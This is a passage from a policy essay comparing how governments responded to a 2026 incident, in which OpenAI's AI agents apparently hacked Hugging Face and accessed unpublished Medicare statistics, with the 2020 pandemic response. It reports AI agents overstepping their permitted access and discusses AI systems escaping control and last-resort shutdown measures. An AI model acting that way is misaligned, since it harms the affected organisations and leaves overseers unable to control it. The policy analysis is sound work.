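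The next day the public learned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. This was 71 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the inquiry had reportedly begun before the admission, so the 71 days don't measure the FTC's response time. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) noted that the inquiry's scope was undisclosed. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reported that the FTC had issued subpoenas by 15 October.

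California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for allegedly endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He relied on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

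The FTC and California could act within months because they used powers they already had. This fits the prediction, but opening a case is only a decision. If the delivery lag ends when a company has to change something, neither had delivered by mid-November, and court cases often take years.

Australia is planning a new AI safety regulator, and its first steps were quick. It had announced an urgent review by 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, and the government announced its plans for the regulator.

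The review recommended only that Australia "consider" requiring companies to report AI incidents, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although some press accounts reported that Australia would require it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no rule or start date. National standards on how to report incidents are due by the end of 2026, and legislation is due in 2027. The prediction about new agencies will be wrong if the new regulator takes its first enforcement action before 10 November 2027.

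### What reporting deadlines would have changed

Several governments already have rules for reporting AI incidents. The terms below are as commonly reported.

| Place | In force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm |
| California | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
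| New York | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

Such deadlines normally run from when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access on 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and Australia heard about it 84 days after it happened. A 72-hour deadline would have reduced the 84 days to 58, and a 15-day deadline would have reduced them to 70. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 55 days.

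A look at unpublished Medicare statistics probably wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident anyway, because most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. But with a low threshold, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports and sort them as slowly as Britain sorted offers of PPE.

The EU's powers are potentially the strongest, because the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines without waiting for a new law. Lawyers can still dispute what the Commission is entitled to see. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

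The United States and China also reportedly agreed in late September to open a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, but only if each side has someone on duty who can judge the message and reach a decision-maker. The unread email in Australia shows how easily a message can be missed, even between a company and a friendly government.

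### Plans for an AI emergency

Researchers had identified most of these gaps before 2026. Wasil and colleagues focused on the US government's ability to detect and prepare for urgent threats. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in a 2024 paper that the UK government lacked an effective way to learn about AI incidents as they emerged.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by researchers at the policy research organization RAND, covers detection, escalation and containment, which correspond roughly to the three lags. In the Medicare incident, detection took longest, and escalation failed twice, first at OpenAI and then in Canberra.

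No government has used the plans in these works in a real emergency, so we don't know whether they would succeed. Britain had a pandemic plan, and South Korea had rehearsed an outbreak a month before the real one. Only the rehearsal seems to have helped. One useful exercise would be to send an unannounced message about a fictional AI incident to a public inbox and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

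OpenAI has set itself a similar target. For the most serious alerts, its staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the company published how often it met that limit, outsiders could see how well it keeps its promise.

### How an AI crisis differs from a pandemic

The most serious objection to the comparison is that no AI counterpart to a vaccine is ready. Moderna started with a method that had worked on a related virus, but nobody has a comparable method for making a powerful AI model reliably stay within its instructions. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it in effect quarantined its most advanced models by keeping them off the live internet, partly because of the state of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND examined last resorts against an AI system that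 had escaped control, such as shutting down the internet worldwide, and reportedly found serious problems with all of them.

The 2020 record therefore gives much more reason to expect companies to contain an AI crisis quickly than to expect a fast solution. Ordinary software flaws are easier to deal with because a repair costs almost nothing to copy, but it can still take a long time to reach users. In October, OpenAI disclosed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was dangerous, and had not released a new version at the time.

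Critics can also argue that AI changes too fast for any law to keep up. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Services Australia took more than three times that long to see OpenAI's email.

Infections were doubling every few days in March 2020, yet lawmakers passed large relief packages within about a week. Those laws mostly paid people or restricted what they could do. A law on how to build a safe AI model is harder to write because it has to define technical terms that may soon be out of date. South Korea's emergency testing power avoided this problem because it did not name a particular virus. A government could similarly authorize a regulator to order a temporary pause after a serious incident and let the regulator's staff work out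 the technical details.

The comparison may also be too pessimistic, because only a handful of companies run the most capable AI models, while containing COVID-19 required billions of people to change their behavior and thousands of suppliers to deliver. OpenAI's September pause began within a day. If the danger came from a model that only its developer could run, the developer could pause it faster than any public health measure took effect in 2020.

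That advantage depends on the company noticing the danger and having enough reason to stop. It also makes governments dependent on the company for information, much as foreign laboratories had to wait in January 2020 for China to share the virus's genome. The advantage may not last, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Once people have downloaded an open-source model, its developer can no longer pause every copy.
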